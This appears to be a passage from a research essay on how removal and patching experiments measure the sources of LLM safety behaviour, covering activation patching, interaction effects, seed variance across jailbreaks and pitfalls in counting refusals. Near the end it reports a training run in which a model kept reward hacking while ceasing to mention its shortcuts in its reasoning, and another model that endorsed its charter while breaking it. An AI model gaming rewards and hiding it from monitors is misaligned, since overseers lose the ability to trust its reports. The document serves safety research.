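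To locate the change, Laubrock built hybrid models with the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another. Accuracy was 66 percent when the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, and 36 percent when the two were swapped. The early layers evidently matter, so fine-tuning did more than adjust the wording of the answer in the last layers. These results should be read with some caution because both hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models.

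A second set of interventions copied activations from one checkpoint into the other at chosen places in the prompt. In the middle layer, copying the activations for the text made no difference, but copying those for the question and answer cue after it transferred the whole change. By that depth, the two checkpoints differed in how they used the text to answer the question, which Laubrock calls the read-out, rather than in how they represented it.

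This separation was less clear in the lower layers. In Apertus, the activations for the text carried part of the change in authorship judgments. In Olmo 2, SFT improved the answers about negated statements largely by changing how the model represented the statements. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations for these statements into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82 percent of the improvement. The evidence therefore only partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis.

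The training data may explain why SFT improved one judgment and worsened the other. Olmo 2's SFT data included 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but Laubrock found no requests to judge whether a text was written by an AI. To test this explanation directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the Olmo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled news texts.

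| Test texts | Conversations only | With labelled news texts |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 48% | 94% |
| Textbook summaries | 47% | 84% |
| Short chat messages | 51% | 34% |

Probes on the texts' activations worked about equally well with and without the added labels, so the training had mainly changed the read-out from these activations. The experiment did not reproduce the decline seen after Olmo 2's official SFT, which used far more data, so the cause of that decline is still unknown. It also did not involve refusal, where a model has to choose an action as well as judge a text.

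The result for chat messages shows how a small amount of fine-tuning can draw on patterns from pre-training. Laubrock built a probe for AI-written news from the base model and applied it to the chat messages. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models trained on labelled news, and hardly at all with those of models trained on random labels. The base model already represented the features that distinguish AI-written news from human news, and fine-tuning taught it to use them in its answers. The features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chat messages, so the model's answers became worse than guessing.

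## What removal experiments can and cannot show

The figures in this table are invented. They show the share of harmful requests that each of four versions of a model refuses. The versions differ in whether their pre-training text included safety material and whether they had safety post-training.

| | No safety post-training | Safety post-training |
|---|---|---|
| No safety text in pre-training | 10% | 85% |
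| Safety text in pre-training | 50% | 90% |

A developer who has the full recipe and removes the post-training sees refusal fall from 90 to 50 percent. Removing the pre-training text instead lowers it by only 5 points. A second developer, who starts with neither component, finds that adding the text alone raises refusal by 40 points and adding the post-training alone raises it by 75. Both developers' measurements are correct, but the first will probably conclude that the text hardly matters, while the second will conclude that both components matter a great deal.

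### Back-up causes

The two developers disagree because the components do partly the same job. When one is missing, the other covers for it, so removing either one alone understates what it can do. The two single removals cost 45 points in total, but removing both costs 80. The two single additions bring 115 points in total, but adding both also brings only 80. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is the interaction:

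$$(90-10)-(85-10)-(50-10)=-35$$

An interaction of zero would mean the effects add up. A negative interaction means they overlap, as here and in OpenAI's experiment with rule-based rewards, where removing safety SFT from the full recipe made no measurable difference to safety. The interaction can also be positive, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where safety labels in pre-training made the finished model safer only when SFT used them too.

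Researchers can measure an interaction between two components only if they train all four versions of the model: with both components, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. Each added component doubles the number of versions, so a full test of a recipe with five components would take 32 models, but most studies train two or three.

### Dividing the credit

Epidemiologists have the same problem when several risk factors contribute to a disease. One solution, from 1995, is to remove the factors one after another, record how much each removal reduces the disease, and average the results over all possible orders. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) builds on this method.

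The two components in the invented example can be removed in either order. Removing the post-training first lowers the result by 40 points, and then removing the text lowers it by another 40. Removing the text first lowers it by 5 points, and then removing the post-training lowers it by 75. The average drop is (40 + 75)/2 = 57.5 points for the post-training and (40 + 5)/2 = 22.5 for the text. These averages add up to the total drop of 80 points, whereas the effects of the single removals and the single additions did not.

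These averages don't answer most practical questions, and no experiment on this model would produce a difference of 22.5 points. A developer deciding whether to drop the text from the full recipe needs to know that doing so loses 5 points. Someone who expects users to remove the safety post-training by fine-tuning is more interested in the 40 points that the text adds on its own.

The shares also depend on how we count the components. Suppose post-training consists of SFT and preference training, and either alone has the full effect. The three components can then be ordered in six ways, and the average for the pre-training text falls from 22.5 to 16.7 points, although the text and all the models are unchanged.

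Ferguson and colleagues also point out that risk factors affect each other. A better diet lowers blood pressure, so treating blood pressure afterwards prevents fewer strokes. Similarly, pre-training text can change what post-training does to a model, in which case part of the text's effect comes through post-training.

In the example, the single removals account for 45 of the 80 points, and the other 35 are the overlap between the two sources. The first developer might misread those 35 points and look for a third source that does not exist. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar inference in cancer research, where an estimate of about 25 percent for the major risk factors for breast cancer has led people to say that the remaining 75 percent is not understood.

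Retraining a model for every removal takes a lot of computation, so some researchers estimate the effect instead. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a training stage as the difference between the finished model's performance and that of a model that skipped the stage. They estimate this difference from a record of the original training run. Their estimate for a group of training steps is the sum of the estimates for each step. Even if their method were exact for each component in the invented example, it would therefore predict a loss of 45 points from removing both, rather than 80.

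The method is also least reliable for early stages, because a small change has more steps in which to grow, and the possible error increases exponentially with the number of steps. In a test on photographs of celebrities, the estimates correlated at 0.84 with the results of actual retraining for the last of three stages, but at only 0.55 for the first. This problem affects pre-training most, since it is the earliest stage. Researchers also cannot remove pre-training entirely, because the model would be unable to write. They can only replace part of the text with something else, and the result depends on the replacement.

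### Models that match after SFT and then diverge

An experiment's result can also depend on when in training it stops. *Similar Models Learn Differently* starts from a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. The researchers made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text described harmful requests, along with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. All six then had the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on UltraFeedback.

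The table shows the average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests. The last row is for a model that went straight to SFT without the extra text.

| Last pre-training text | Refusal after SFT | Points lost in DPO | Refusal after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 89.5% | 32.2 | 57.3% |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 | 64.2% |
| No extra text | 87.6% | 37.8 | 49.8% |

Of the first two models, the one trained on the safety text refuses 7 points more often after DPO. Comparing them only after SFT would suggest that the text had no effect on refusal. DPO lowers refusal by anywhere from 24 to 38 points with the same preference data and settings, so the experiment gives no single figure for its effect.

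DPO moved the safety model's weights as far as the web model's, so a smaller change in weights does not explain why the safety model kept its refusals. Memorised refusal phrases alone do not explain it either, since text about principles for AI systems contained more such phrases but gave no consistent protection. The researchers could not find the mechanism inside the models.

Two further models were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. Refusal fell by about 21 points during DPO in the model trained on the safety text last, and by about 36 points in the model trained on it first. Order does not have this effect on every constraint, because the aligned stories in *Alignment Pretraining* reduced misaligned choices in the finished models whether they came early or late.

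The result also held without DPO, when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the web and safety models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task equally well, but the web model lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety model lost 6.1. In an older Pythia model, DPO lowered refusal by 25.3 points in the web version and 10.5 in the safety version. That comparison is harder to interpret because the safety version started almost 5 points lower.

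The effect nearly disappears at a realistic scale. When the researchers added the 500 million tokens after 504 billion tokens of pre-training instead of 49 billion, the advantage of the safety text fell from 9 points to 3, which is within the variation between runs. After 4 trillion tokens it was about half a point. The effect seems to depend on the safety text's share of all the training data so far, which was about 1 percent in the main experiment. To reach that share after Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, a developer would need roughly 60 billion tokens of safety text. That is more than half of Olmo 3's mid-training mix, so the experiment is better evidence that such path dependence exists than that it matters much in current models.

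### How much changes by chance

Two training runs with the same data and settings produce different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the seed affects safety. They used 1-billion-parameter base models that another group had pre-trained on 25 different datasets, with three seeds for each dataset. They gave every base model the same safety post-training twice, with different seeds, which made 150 models. Each model responded 20 times to each of about 3,200 harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks.

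The researchers then calculated how closely the prompts that get past one model's refusals match those that get past another's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts work equally often on both models.

| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same pre-training data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Different pre-training data | 0.779 |

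Changing only the seed of the pre-training run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. So if two models with different pre-training data fail on different prompts, most of the difference would probably have appeared even if the data had been the same. Even when Chang and colleagues repeated one run with its original seed, tiny differences in how the processors carried out the calculations lowered the correlation to 0.844.

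The overall refusal rate depends more on the data than refusals of individual prompts do. The pre-training dataset accounts for about 49 percent of the variation in that rate, the particular pre-training run for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent, though all three figures are uncertain. Removal experiments that compare overall rates are therefore more reliable than those that compare individual prompts. Even so, comparing two datasets using one model for each ranked them in the wrong order in 23.4 percent of cases, judged against the average of all six models for each dataset.

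### How many runs are enough

Repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed can change how often a model fulfils harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless instructions five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, one copy fulfilled 73 percent of harmful requests and another 82 percent. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the cost.

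A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many runs an experiment needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ points between two versions, at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about

$$n\approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each version, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, a single model typically missed its dataset's average by 3.44 points. With this value for $s$, the formula gives the following numbers.

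| True difference | Runs needed of each version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 |
| 5 points | 8 |
| 3 points | 21 |
| 2 points | 47 |

Two runs are too few in practice, because researchers also have to estimate $s$ from their own runs. Three or four is a realistic minimum for large effects. The value of $s$ will differ for larger models and other tests, but as a rule of thumb, a difference of less than about 10 points between two single models could easily be due to chance.

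The Geodesic team's aligned stories left a 24-point gap after post-training, which by this standard is too large to be chance if the team's runs varied by a similar amount. Removing documents about AI made a difference of only 6 points, which might not appear in a second pair of models.

Which part of training to repeat depends on the claim. If an experiment changes the pre-training text, repeating only the post-training misses much of the variation. *Similar Models Learn Differently* used three seeds for SFT and DPO, so its error margins do not include variation in pre-training, although the similar result with Pythia is reassuring. An experiment that changes only post-training takes less compute to do well. Researchers can fine-tune several base models with and without the component being tested and compare the two versions of each, so that differences between the base models largely cancel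 out.

Collecting more responses per prompt reduces the error caused by randomness in a model's answers. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), testing each prompt once puts 7.6 percent of prompts in the wrong category, while ten or more responses make the classification 98 percent reliable. But even a very precise measurement of one model does not show how another training run would turn out.

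A removal experiment may need a further control, because adding a component also adds training, which could itself change the model's behaviour. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and this copy was much less harmful than those trained on the original answers. Most of the damage therefore came from the content of the original answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

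### Counting refusals

Counting stock phrases such as "I cannot" works for comparing refusal rates if the models refuse in the same style, but post-training changes style as well as behaviour. In an invented example, two models each refuse 70 of 100 harmful requests. The first nearly always apologises, and a keyword count catches 95 percent of its refusals. The second, which had no training in how to phrase a refusal, explains its reasons in its own words, and the count catches 60 percent. The measured refusal rates are therefore 66.5 and 42 percent. A researcher would report that leaving out the training lowered the refusal rate by 24.5 percentage points, although it changed only the wording of the refusals.

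The usual check is to repeat the count with a trained classifier, a model that judges refusal from the meaning of the text. *Similar Models Learn Differently* used ten stock phrases to count refusals for its main results, then repeated the count with WildGuard, a public classifier. The two methods agreed on 97 to 99 percent of responses. Across five sets of prompts, the average advantage of the safety text was 9.3 points with the stock phrases and 8.2 with WildGuard.

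Agreement between two methods does not show that either is right, and WildGuard makes serious mistakes on other material. In the study by Chang and colleagues, it classified 52.8 percent of responses to disguised requests as non-refusals. The researchers checked a sample by hand and corrected this to 27.8 percent, which means nearly half of the apparent failures were refusals that WildGuard had missed. These errors affected the comparison between models less than the absolute rate. For four models whose responses the researchers labelled by hand, sharing a pre-training run raised the correlation by 0.156 using the human labels and by 0.203 using WildGuard's. Errors do little harm to a comparison if they affect both sides equally, but researchers have to check that they do.

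Some results depend on the method used to measure them. *Similar Models Learn Differently* also tested the six models for sycophancy. The models' ranking changed depending on whether the researchers compared the probabilities of two answers, made the same comparison in chat format, or let the models write a reply, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the test.

Refusal may also be the wrong measure. The model that had safety text last refused more harmful requests after DPO, but it also refused more harmless ones. When WildGuard rated how harmful the responses were, rather than whether they were refusals, the difference between the safety and web models was weak at most. Some of the requests that the web model no longer refused must therefore have received harmless answers. Judged by harmfulness, the safety text mostly preserved a tendency to refuse rather than a constraint on harmful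 responses.

### Rewards that change what a model says about itself

Training can also change the evidence that researchers rely on. A reasoning model's written thoughts often reveal whether it is reward hacking, which means earning its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

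Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), explains that the 61 percent refers to how often words associated with hacking appeared. Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent over the same training. If we treat those signs as a count, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. A researcher who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty had greatly improved the behaviour, when the behaviour had got worse.

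Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, and the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This removal experiment indicates that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model in the other run to stop mentioning them. The experiment was small, did not contribute to any released model, and concerned shortcuts, not refusal. But the same problem could affect any constraint that researchers measure by what a model says. In a related case, the model that Baines and colleagues trained went on endorsing its charter while breaking it.

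### Scale and access

Most of the controlled experiments use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters because larger models require too much computing. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pre-trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, with each run taking about 15,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor. At that size, detecting a 3-point difference between two pre-training texts, with 21 runs of each, would take about 630,000 hours, and the best current models are far larger.

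Results from small models do not always carry over to larger ones. In Olmo 3's instruct models, for example, DPO made refusals of disguised requests less discriminating at 32 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. Chang and colleagues found similar variation between runs at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, which is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is much smaller than either Olmo model.

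Companies can run removal experiments on their largest models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only SFT after pre-training. The two kinds of model were very similar in how often they refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones unsafely, chose wrongly in ethical dilemmas and cheated on a programming task. Evidence from removal experiments at this scale is rare and valuable.

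The models did as well without the later stages, but, as with any single removal, this doesn't show that those stages would have no effect on a model with weaker SFT. SFT may already have the same effects. The experiment also doesn't separate pre-training from SFT, because every model had both. The error margins reflect only uncertainty from the tests, not variation between training runs.

People outside the companies can rarely repeat such work, because the leading developers seldom release the base versions of their strongest models or the data used to train them. The substitutes are imperfect, since an open base model may already have learned from assistant conversations, and a helpful-only model may have had extra training against refusal. Outside researchers can test claims about the fully open Olmo models, but they have to rely on what Google publishes to assess claims about Gemini's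 SFT.
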